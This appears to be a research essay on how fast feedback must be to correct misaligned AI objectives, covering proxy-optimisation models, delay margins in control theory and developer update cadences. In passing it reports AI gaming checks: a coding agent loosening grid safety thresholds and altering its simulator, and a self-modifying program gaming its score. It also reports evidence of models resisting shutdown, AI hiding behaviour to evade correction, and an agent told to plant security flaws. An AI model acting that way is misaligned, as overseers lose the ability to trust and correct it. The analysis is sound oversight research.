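A similar mismatch could affect governments and other institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does a large share of all research, its growth rate would determine how fast total research grows.

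The paper illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

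Faster technological change would be a problem because people would still need as long as before to think, talk and learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to a century of technological change at the usual pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Some institutions also have fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. If technology advanced ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

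Institutions would then have little time to learn by slow trial and error. Wiener had similarly argued that by the time people had enough experience to properly program machines for fighting a nuclear war, the techniques of war would have changed, and the wars that provided the experience would probably have wiped humanity out. Programmers would have to use war games instead, and a machine might learn to win on points while sacrificing the country.

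This argument goes beyond correcting individual AI systems. A company might fix every fault in its model within a day, while a government still needs years to agree on rules for a weapon the model helped someone invent. Faster updates to the model would not help the government much.

How little time people would have depends on the field. Forethought expects the greatest acceleration where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* puts more weight on these limits and expects major breakthroughs to take months or years even with superintelligence, which would give institutions more time to respond. Forethought also allows that superintelligent advisers could help people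 make decisions, though people would still have to think about the advice and their institutions would have to meet and act on it.

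## The view that it depends on relative speed: a model of objectives updated at intervals

Wiener's warning applies when people cannot interfere with a machine in time, and the case for regular revision requires that they can. A third position accepts each argument where its condition holds, so the answer depends on how much a system changes between corrections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this position mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They prove that the harm from pursuing a fixed, incomplete objective can eventually exceed any bound. They also prove that, under further assumptions, people can avoid this by updating the objective often enough for the system's speed.

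### What a fixed proxy costs

In the model, people care about *L* attributes of the world and want more of each. They cannot change the world themselves, so they work through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. They also cannot list everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy objective that covers *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

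Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward the system for revenue and engagement quality only. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can fall below zero and the reward is the sum of the two rewarded attributes, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, whereas 5 of each of the four would have given 20.

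Theorem 1 shows that if the robot reaches a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy rewards.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This tends to happen when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or is harder to achieve than the one before. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Under these conditions, a robot that pursues any fixed incomplete proxy for long enough will cause a loss greater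 than any given amount, whichever route it takes.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the first condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may prevent any overall loss. In one of his examples, happiness and beauty both start at 2, and a system maximises happiness alone. Beauty falls to zero, but happiness rises to about 4.25, so the total is slightly higher than before. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, and pursuing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

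Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it reaches its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a robot pursuing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The loss may be limited, and Neth notes that the result doesn't show how long it takes to occur. That is a serious gap in a dispute about timing, and the second half of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper partly fills it.

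### Updating the proxy

In the interactive version, people review the robot every δ units of time. They see everything that has happened so far and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. The robot pursues its current proxy until the next review.

This does not help against the worst possible robot. Suppose the robot raises revenue by 0.01 units a week while cutting diversity by 100. Its proxy score is going up, so it is doing what people told it to do. The losses could be even larger. By Proposition 3, people who want to guard against the worst case should switch the robot off at once, which means they gain nothing from it.

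Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it does not waste resources. It may still reduce diversity, but only as much as it needs to for revenue or engagement. More exactly, the robot never moves to a state if another possible state would score at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more.

People also have to choose the proxy well. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the value people would gain from slightly more of it, divided by the resources the increase would use. According to Theorem 3, if the proxy covers the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities and scores them as people do, then within some region around the present state, any improvement an efficient robot makes to the proxy also improves true value. The gain grows in proportion to the distance the robot moves from that state,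 while the error from using a proxy grows with the square of the distance, so the gain is larger over a short enough distance.

Proposition 4 adds time to the model. If reviews are δ apart and the robot's speed is below ε, it can move no further than ε × δ between them. If the ball of that radius around the current state lies inside the region from Theorem 3, true value is certain to improve. People can then choose a new proxy for the new state and repeat the process until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as requiring that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react.

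The proposition makes the third position precise. Its condition limits the product of the robot's speed and the time between reviews, so neither alone determines whether the guarantee holds. A robot that becomes ten times faster needs reviews ten times as often to keep the same guarantee.

The mathematics behind this is ordinary. In the reviews that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer compared the two results to climbing a hill by taking small steps uphill. Another pointed out that the paper shows interactivity to be sufficient under its assumptions but not necessary. A developer who does not meet the speed condition loses the guarantee but may still avoid harm.

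The paper also considers a robot that leaves every attribute its proxy omits unchanged. Such a robot can safely pursue even a fixed proxy. If people also update the proxy so that it always covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state. But protecting attributes that nobody has listed is hard and sometimes undesirable. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy omits. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

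### A worked illustration

A simplified recommender with illustrative numbers shows how speed and revision interval interact. Suppose people care about revenue, *s*₁, and community well-being, *s*₂. Total value is *s*₁ + *s*₂, and the constraint is *s*₁² + *s*₂² = 100. The system starts at (2, 9.80), where total value is 11.8. Its proxy is revenue alone.

At first, pursuing revenue raises the total, since another unit of it reduces well-being by only about 0.2 units. The total peaks at 14.1 when *s*₁ reaches 7.07, where the two trade one for one. After that, each unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than one unit, so the total falls. It is back to 11.8 at *s*₁ = 9.80 and ends at 10 when no well-being is left.

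An agent that adds 0.5 units of revenue a week reaches the peak after about 10 weeks and causes a net loss after 15.6 weeks. An agent that adds 5 units a week reaches the same two points after about 1 week and 1.6 weeks. Suppose people review both agents every four weeks and tell each to pursue whichever attribute is more sensitive at that time, which in this example is the scarcer one.

| Week of review | Slow agent: revenue, well-being | Total | Fast agent: revenue, well-being | Total |
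|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 9.80 | 11.8 | 2, 9.80 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 4, 9.17 | 13.2 | 10, 0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 6, 8 | 14.0 | 0, 10 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 8, 6 | 14.0 | 10, 0 | 10.0 |

Reviews every four weeks are frequent enough for the slow agent. At week 12 it has passed the peak, but by so little that the total is the same as at week 8, and people can now tell it to pursue well-being. The fast agent has used up all the well-being before the first review. People then change its objective at every review, and it goes from one extreme to the other, always passing through the best state between reviews, when no one can stop it. To get the slow agent's results from the fast one, people would have to review it about every three days.

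The ε in Proposition 4 limits how far all the attributes together can move, including those the proxy leaves out. The slow agent's revenue rises by a steady half unit a week, but the weekly loss of well-being grows from about a tenth of a unit at the start to two-thirds of a unit when revenue reaches 8. A developer who measured the agent's speed by its revenue would therefore underestimate it more and more.

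The safe region also shrinks as the agent approaches the best state. From (7, 7.14), the slow agent can improve matters only until it reaches (7.14, 7), which takes two days. To guarantee an improvement at every step, people would need shorter and shorter intervals between updates. If they only want to stay above the original 11.8, they have more than five weeks.

### What people have to see and know

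The model assumes that people see the state without delay and act on it at once, so a fault can last no longer than one revision interval. Real developers can take much longer to correct a fault. The insurer that edited its prompt every week, for example, took more than two months to fix one. In such cases, the δ in Proposition 4 is better read as the correction lag than as the revision interval. Delay between seeing the state and acting on it also causes further problems.

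People must also know which attributes matter most at each review. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that working this out requires the true measure of value, and that anyone who had it could give it to the robot. Neth agrees, adding that people use proxies because they can't measure everything. The objection is strong, but it slightly overstates what the theorem needs. To choose the next proxy, people need to know what they value near the present state, not how they would rank every possible world. A manager may be able to tell that extra sales aren't worth the customer unhappiness they cause, without having a formula for the ideal company.

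Neth also considers a less demanding method, which he calls chill optimisation. It requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. If things are getting worse, people stop the system, look for a better proxy and try again. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, since value may fall from the start, but it prevents a long decline if people notice in time.

In the recommender illustration, this method makes the four-week interval much riskier. People reviewing the slow agent would see a total of 14.0 at both week 8 and week 12. If they waited for the total to fall before stopping the agent, they would not stop it until week 16, when the total would be 10, below the starting point. How often people need to review a system therefore depends partly on how much they learn from each review. People who know only the direction of change may need to review it more often than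 those who know which attribute has become scarce.

It can be hard to judge even whether a system is helping or harming. Neth points out that the effects of pursuing a proxy may be delayed, and that value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. A system could also be doing some good while someone else makes things worse, in which case people who stopped the system would be correcting the wrong thing.

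*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) contains an extreme case of updates that only seem to be improvements. A program changes itself in rounds, and a check accepts a new version only if it scores better within a time limit. In the example, there are 100 problems with a limit of one minute each. The first version can solve all of them but takes slightly longer than a minute on each, so it scores zero. Each new version solves one more problem immediately and gives up on another. After 50 updates, the score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of problems the program can solve at all has fallen from 100 to 50. More frequent updates would only have caused this loss sooner. The suggested remedy is an occasional check with a longer time limit, which would have caught the fault.

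The model rules out resistance by definition, because the robot always stops when people send the signal to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise that their solution depends on this, and that people must make sure the robot doesn't hinder updates. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is arguably easier to build a system that lets people switch it off than to find the best proxy for every state of the world.

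Two further assumptions limit where the result applies. The first is that the robot is efficient, whereas a real agent may delete a database by mistake and gain nothing from it. The second is that the robot's speed is limited at every moment, which excludes a single act with enormous consequences. If harm compounds, it speeds up as it grows, so an interval that was short enough in the first month may be too long in the third.

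A fourth NeurIPS reviewer rejected the whole set-up, arguing that AI systems would keep doing specific tasks for the foreseeable future and are tested on each one. General-purpose agents have made that objection much weaker. The same reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent what people want, and this doubt remains. The model assumes that people learn nothing that changes their values. If they did, they would need to update the proxy even if the robot had stopped moving.

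### Later results

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has since strengthened the case against fixed objectives. It argues that in a complex environment, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe when pursuing almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than the actions leading to them. Simple or random behaviour would be safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes competence.

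Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The company rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They accept that developers can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but there are too many possible failures to list them all in advance.

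The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors, one that is larger when good outcomes are rarer and one that is larger when any particular outcome is harder to bring about. The second factor matters because a designer who names one good outcome needs to name others in case the agent can't achieve the first.

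The size of the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that on Marklund and colleagues' scale, where 1 is the best possible value, people consider anything below 0.5 catastrophic, that pursuing an arbitrary goal gives a value of about 0.01 even after allowing for variation, and that the most achievable outcome is within reach one time in a million. The formula then gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the amount could be much larger, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

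The theory covers only an objective that designers set once, before the agent learns about its environment, which is an important limit for the dispute about revision. Marklund and colleagues think that an agent should do better if its objective keeps changing as it learns from people. The designer could comment on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what people want. They leave to future work the question of when such updating can prevent a catastrophe. Their paper therefore supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 but gives no evidence for or against Proposition 4.

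They do prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor objective useful. In the proof, the limit keeps the agent's choices close to those it would make without any information. This differs from a speed limit, since an agent could follow a cautious policy quickly or an extreme one slowly. But the result supports the idea that how hard a system pursues a flawed objective matters as well as how flawed the objective is.

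In a companion paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise a question about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's standard of success. They compare the outcome of deploying an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, then measure how far the outcome falls from that baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, but not catastrophically.

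Proposition 4 guarantees only an improvement on the starting state. In that model, the starting state is the same as the baseline, which is what people would achieve without the agent, because people can't change anything themselves. In a simple example from the companion paper, people would have continued to improve matters without the agent. The baseline there is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from later human progress, so an agent that kept everything as it was would achieve only 4.1. Regular revision could thus keep a system above its starting point and still leave people worse off than if they had never used it.

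A proxy can also fail if it covers every attribute but weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to such proxies. It gives the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

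People must therefore get the weights right as well as the list. But a wrong weight isn't always harmful. In the recommender illustration, a fixed proxy that gives well-being a tenth of its proper weight lowers the total from 11.8 to about 10.9, while one that gives it half its proper weight raises the total to 13.4. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies of this kind exist under certain conditions, but they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

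Some experimental evidence also suggests that revision helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations of training on human feedback, in which a language model is trained to score highly with a second model that predicts people's judgements. The researchers revised the second model in rounds and used a third as the true standard, so they could see when the language model was exploiting errors in the predictions. It did so less with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

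The most reliable method in these simulations was to start each round from the original language model, so that habits learned from an earlier, worse objective didn't carry over. A developer can similarly roll back a deployed agent, though this doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

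## How much delay a feedback loop can tolerate

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out the delay between seeing a problem and correcting it. Such delays also arise in flying aircraft, running power stations and managing epidemics. Control engineers can calculate how much delay a feedback loop tolerates.

### Growth and delayed correction

Suppose a company's agents copy from a shared database, and each faulty record leads them to write more faulty records. Let *x*(*t*) be the number of faulty records at time *t* and *p* their growth rate. Staff remove faulty records at a rate proportional to the number that existed τ days earlier, since that is the latest count they can act on. The number then changes according to

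*x*′(*t*) = *p*·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t* − τ),

where *k* is the strength of the correction. If *k* is 0.3 a day, for example, staff remove records at a daily rate of 30% of the old count.

Without any delay, the equation becomes *x*′ = (*p* − *k*)*x*, so the number shrinks whenever *k* is greater than *p*. With a delay, the correction must also be prompt enough. As the delay gets longer, *x* starts to swing above and below its target, and at a critical delay the swings no longer die out. At that point the equation has a solution that oscillates steadily at some frequency ω. Substituting this solution gives *p* = *k* cos ωτ and ω = *k* sin ωτ, and squaring and adding the two gives ω = √(*k*² − *p*²). The loop is therefore stable only if *k* > *p* and

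τ < arccos(*p*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *p*²).

A count of records cannot be negative, so where *x* swings above and below zero, it is better to read *x* as the difference between a quantity and the level people want to hold it at.

The stronger the correction, the less delay the loop can tolerate. If *k* is twice *p*, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.6/*p*. As *k* falls towards *p*, this limit rises towards 1/*p*, or 1.44 doubling times, but never reaches it. With the best choice of *k*, the harm shrinks at a rate of 1/τ − *p*, which falls to zero as the delay τ rises to 1/*p*, so correction works very slowly when the delay is close to 1/*p*.

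If the faulty records double every three days, *p* is 0.231 a day and 1/*p* is 4.3 days. The table compares three correction lags.

| Correction lag | Growth before the first correction lands | Strengths that work | Fastest halving of the harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.26 times | 1 to 6.2 times *p* | 0.9 days |
| 4 days | 2.5 times | 1 to 1.12 times *p* | 37 days |
| 14 days | 25 times | none | never |

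A lag of four days is technically short enough, but staff would have to match the growth rate almost exactly. If they removed records too slowly, the number would keep growing, and if they removed them a little too quickly, it would swing more and more widely. With a one-day lag, they could misjudge the right removal rate by a factor of two or more and still succeed.

Each limit on the lag is a fixed number of doubling times. If the agents worked twice as fast, so that the records doubled every day and a half instead of every three days, all the limits would halve.

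### The limit for more sophisticated correction

Staff can do better than respond to a single old count if they also look at how quickly the number is rising or falling. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that this helps only up to a point for linear time-invariant controllers. These controllers respond in proportion to what they observe and follow the same rule at all times, but they may use the whole history of observations.

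The delay margin of such a controller is the longest delay for which it stabilises the process at every shorter delay. Engineers require stability at every shorter delay because they often know only the maximum delay. For a harm with one steadily growing component, *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives a limit of 2/*p*, where *p* is the growth rate. This is about 2.9 doubling times, or 8.7 days if the harm doubles every three days. A four-day lag is well within the limit, and a 14-day lag is well beyond it.

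In the simplest case, a controller can be designed to tolerate a delay as close to 2/*p* as the designer likes. However, Middleton and Miller warn that their controller is not meant for practical use, because small errors in the model could make it fail. For processes with several growing components, Ringh and colleagues say that finding the exact maximum delay is an unsolved problem.

The limit is also lower if a correction makes matters worse at first. For example, if a company announces that it will close a loophole, people may rush to use it before the deadline. If this setback has a time scale of 1/*z*, and *z* is greater than *p*, the limit becomes 2/*p* − 2/*z*. A setback with a time scale of one day would lower the 8.7-day limit to 6.7 days.

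In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, Casella (2020) applied this kind of analysis to a real case of compounding harm. Casella found that a controller can cope with reasonable errors in its assumptions only if the delay is less than about 0.225 doubling times, which is about 16 hours when the doubling time is three days.

Governments responded much more slowly. Casella estimated that infections in China, Italy, France and the UK were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days just before full lockdown took effect. New measures took 9 to 12 days to show up in case reports, and deciding on and introducing them took another two to four days. A government that tried to hold infections at a chosen level by tightening and loosening restrictions would therefore have been using information that was much too old. Casella concluded that this approach could work reliably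 only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise that limit only to 1.2.

But lockdowns worked despite the same delays, because they were strong enough to turn growth into decline. Because of the delays, active cases still grew eightfold in Italy and tenfold in France between the start of lockdown and the peak.

The difference matters for AI because developers can often shut a system down as well as adjust it. If staff could stop all copying from the database after 14 days, they would have 25 times as many faulty records, but the number would stop growing. A delay that rules out fine adjustment may still leave time for an emergency stop, if people can tolerate the damage done by then.

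### What knowing the delay can and cannot do

A team that knows the growth rate, the delay and its own past corrections can estimate the current number of faults from an old count. If there were 100 faulty records four days ago and no correction has taken effect since, there are about 252 now. The team can base its next correction on that estimate and allow for earlier corrections that haven't taken effect yet, so that it doesn't correct the same fault twice.

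In theory, such a controller can stabilise the process at any fixed delay if its knowledge is perfect. This is consistent with the 2/*p* limit, which applies to controllers that must work at every delay up to the maximum. *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant can be stabilized ...* (2017) describes another way to exploit a known delay. The designer makes the loop stable at short delays and in a separate range of longer ones, which can lie beyond the usual limit, but the loop is unstable at delays between the two ranges. A team that had tuned its corrections to a 14-day lag could therefore lose control if it shortened the lag to 10 days without retuning them.

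Prediction errors also grow the further ahead the team predicts. If the true growth rate is 10% higher than the team thinks, the true number will be about 2% higher than its estimate after one day and 38% higher after 14 days.

A harm that starts at size *x*₀ will grow to *x*₀e^(*p*τ) before the first correction takes effect, no matter how much people know and even if every correction is perfect. To prevent this growth, people would have to act before the harm appears.

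### Old information and too little information

The revision interval adds to the age of the information developers act on. Suppose the staff in the database example change their removal rate once a week, and each count takes them one day to process. Each new rate is based on a count that is one day old, and just before the next change that count is eight days old. Its average age is 4.5 days, slightly more than the 4.3-day limit for proportional correction.

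Solving the equation for weekly changes confirms that no strength of proportional correction works in this case. If the staff changed the rate every day, any strength between 1 and 3.8 times *p* would work. With weekly changes and instant processing of the counts, the strength would have to stay below 1.5 times *p*. Shortening the interval between changes cannot make up for a long processing delay, but a long interval can make correction fail in a loop that is otherwise fast enough.

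The information must be recent, and it must also arrive at a high enough rate. Suppose people know that the number of faulty records is between 0 and 1,000. Three days later, if nobody has intervened, it could be anywhere between 0 and 2,000. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether it is above 1,000, halves the range, back to a width of 1,000. That answer provides one bit of information, so people need about one bit per doubling time just to stop their uncertainty from growing.

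*The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) gives this limit as *p*/ln 2 bits per unit of time. Reducing the harm takes more information than containing it. If a harm would naturally double every three days, people need at least two bits every three days to halve it over the same period. When several independent harms are growing, their requirements add up. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) studies the same question for processes with random disturbances and noisy measurements.

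An alarm's timing can provide information. If an alarm goes off whenever an error reaches a known size, people know how large the error is at that moment. Khojasteh and colleagues show that when messages arrive promptly enough, such alarms can stabilise a process while sending data well below the usual limit of one bit per doubling time. Delay makes the timing less informative. For the alarm rule they study, the advantage disappears once the delay reaches one doubling time, and with longer delays the sensor must send data faster than the usual limit.

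A company that monitors its AI systems collects far more than a few bits a day, so it is unlikely to lack data, but it needs data about the harm itself. The insurer whose agent asked customers for documents they had already sent had plenty of data on how quickly it closed claims, and almost none of it helped reveal the fault.

### Overcorrection

Delay can cause trouble even when an error wouldn't grow on its own. Suppose an agent approves ten too many insurance claims a day and would continue to do so if nobody intervened. Its developers keep adjusting its strictness at a daily rate equal to one-fifth of the error ten days earlier.

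The error falls by two claims a day and reaches zero on day 5. But the developers are still seeing reports of the old error, so they keep making the agent stricter until day 15, when it is approving 15 too few claims a day. They then loosen it for too long as well, and around day 34 it is approving about 21 too many, so the error is growing with each correction.

With *p* = 0, the condition for stability becomes *k*τ < π/2, or about 1.57. In this example, *k*τ is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is above this limit. If the developers adjusted the agent half as strongly, *k*τ would be 1 and the loop would be stable. The error would swing from ten too many to five too few, then back to about two too many, and gradually die out.

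*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) finds the same factor in an epidemic model in which the authorities tighten restrictions in proportion to past infections. The model is stable near its target if the delay is less than π/2 times the average time a person is infectious.

When a harm does not grow by itself, developers can always allow for a longer delay by making their corrections gentler. Middleton and Miller prove that in such cases there is no upper limit on the delay a suitable controller can tolerate. Compounding harm limits how gentle the corrections can be, because the harm keeps growing if they are weaker than its growth rate.

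### Unstable aircraft

In a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, published as Stein (2003), the Honeywell engineer Gunter Stein explained the problem using a broomstick balanced upright on a hand. A long stick is easy to balance, but a short one falls too quickly for a person to react. Stein said that balancing becomes much harder when the stick is about a foot and a half long.

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted instability because it made the aircraft more efficient at supersonic speeds. At some lower speeds, any small pitching movement grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

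The aircraft needed computers to fly it, but they could not respond arbitrarily fast either. Stein estimated that the control system as a whole worked predictably for movements up to about 40 radians per second, or roughly six cycles per second. This range is the available bandwidth, Ω*ₐ*. Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others, and the faster the instability grows, the more amplification there must be in total. If the controller has to perform well up to a frequency Ω₁, the largest amplification is at least

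exp[(π*p* + Ω₁)/Ω*ₐ*].

For the X-29, with *p* = 6 and Ω₁ = 3, this is about 1.7. With half the available bandwidth, the value would have been about 3.

Several design teams failed to find a controller for the X-29 aircraft that met the usual military safety margins. According to Stein, they argued for a long time about who was making a mistake before they realised that no controller could meet those margins. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, and the X-29 had less than seven times. The aircraft flew with special permission and completed 374 test flights without an accident, so missing the target reduced its margin for error but did not make failure certain.

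Grauer re-examined the case in the NASA study *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* and confirmed that 40 radians per second was a suitable figure, but found that Stein had misidentified the cause. Stein had attributed the figure to the aircraft's structure and the speed of its computers, but it depended mainly on how the actuators interacted with the control software. Better software had raised it from about 25 radians per second.

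Grauer then applied the method to a newer aircraft, the X-59. It was only about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure also started to vibrate at about half the frequency, so it wasn't much easier to control. The method made the X-59 look less safe than detailed models did. Grauer concluded that Stein's approach gives useful insight but is too imprecise for designing a controller. Any similar estimate for an AI deployment would be rougher, because engineers know far more about the physics of an aircraft than about how an AI deployment behaves.

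Stein also stressed that controllers have limited strength. In the database example, suppose staff can remove at most 100 faulty records a day. Once there are more than 433, the agents create new ones faster than staff can remove them, so the number grows however quickly staff respond. If staff make the first correction one day after the fault begins, they can recover from a starting number of up to about 344. That limit falls to about 172 with a four-day lag and 17 with a 14-day lag.

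Stein's example of this was the 1986 Chernobyl accident. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The power grew at a rate of about 1.5 to 2 per second, much slower than the X-29's instability. But the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods and switched off some of the automatic shutdown circuits. When the power started to rise, the control system inserted the available rods at full speed, but this was too slow to stop the rise. Stein thought the shutdown circuits could have saved the plant if nobody had been able to disable them.

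### Harms for which relative speed is not decisive

Feedback doesn't have to outpace harm when the harm doesn't compound. If an agent wrongly refuses ten claims a day, each day of delay adds ten more wrong refusals but doesn't make the problem harder to fix.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a result of this kind for AI agents. In their method, an agent proposes several actions, and a group of weaker AI models scores how far each action departs from a safe default. The agent chooses based on each action's apparent usefulness minus a penalty for departing from the default. The method increases the penalty's weight after each harmful outcome and reduces it slightly after each harmless one. The aim is to keep the average loss near a chosen target α, where each round's loss is between 0 and 1.

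If the controller learns about each loss at most *D* rounds late, the average loss after round *t* is no more than

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + *D* + 1]/(*t* + 1).

Here λ₀ is the initial weight of the penalty, λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the safe default, and η determines how quickly the weight changes. The delay adds at most *D*/(*t* + 1) to the bound. For a delay of 50 rounds, that is at most about 0.05 after 1,000 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. The bound never allows more than *D* of extra loss in total.

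Because the delay is measured in rounds, action speed still affects the number of additional losses. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and the results arrive a day late, *D* is 24,000. The average eventually returns to the target, but up to 24,000 additional losses may be more than a company or its customers can bear.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a coding agent that they had secretly told, about half the time, to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution. With a target of 5%, the method chose flawed code in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% when the agent was unrestrained. The share of tasks solved also fell, from 29.0% to 14.3%. The controller learned the result of each choice immediately, so the test gives no direct evidence of how well the method copes with delay.

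The guarantee depends on a harmless default and on a cap on the loss in any one round. Under such a cap, a catastrophe in one round out of 10,000 would raise the average loss by at most 0.0001. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

Feedback on the result of an irreversible act always comes too late, but feedback on the act's early stages can still help if those stages are visible and reversible. A driver who drifts towards a cliff has many chances to steer away before going over the edge.

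### What the linear equation leaves out

The delay equation assumes that a harm grows at the same rate however large it becomes, but growth usually slows as there are fewer records left to corrupt or people left to affect. An unstable loop therefore means that the correction cannot hold the harm near the chosen level, not that the harm will grow forever. The level at which it stops could be trivial or disastrous.

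The equation also treats correction as a continuous effort proportional to the harm. This describes staff who clean up faulty records better than developers who release a software fix. A fix may stop the agents from writing new faulty records, which changes *p* itself, as the lockdowns did, or it may have no effect, however quickly it arrives.

Developers also change their correction rule over time as they learn from mistakes, hire more staff, and revise what they measure. Middleton and Miller note that controllers whose rules vary over time can in theory have a delay margin of any length. Casella likewise says that no theorem shows that every possible policy shares the limits of linear control. The 2/*p* limit is therefore a useful benchmark for a fixed correction routine, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every developer.

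Finally, the equation assumes that the growth rate and the delay don't depend on what the harmful system is trying to do. A virus can evolve, but it doesn't plan around efforts to control it. An AI system that tried to avoid correction might hide its behaviour, which would lengthen τ, or wait until the harm could grow faster than people expected. If a team had calculated a safe delay from the system's past behaviour, that delay could then be too long.

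## How long developers take to correct a deployed system

All the limits in the delay equations depend on the correction lag. Anyone can calculate the lag for a past fault if the developer publishes enough dates. The dates companies published in 2025 and 2026 show that some faults lasted less than a week and others more than half a year. Most of the difference came from how long it took someone to notice the fault.

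### How often developers change their models

A September 2026 Anthropic report on security incidents mentions seven models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.6, which the company was still testing in January. That is about one model every five weeks, though some may have been released together. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in the year after its release in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks.

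The documents that describe how models should behave change less regularly. OpenAI published five dated versions of its Model Spec in 2025, between 45 and 154 days apart. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026.

If a fix has to wait for the next model, and models come out every five weeks, the average wait is about two and a half weeks after someone knows what to fix.

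### Four faults with published dates

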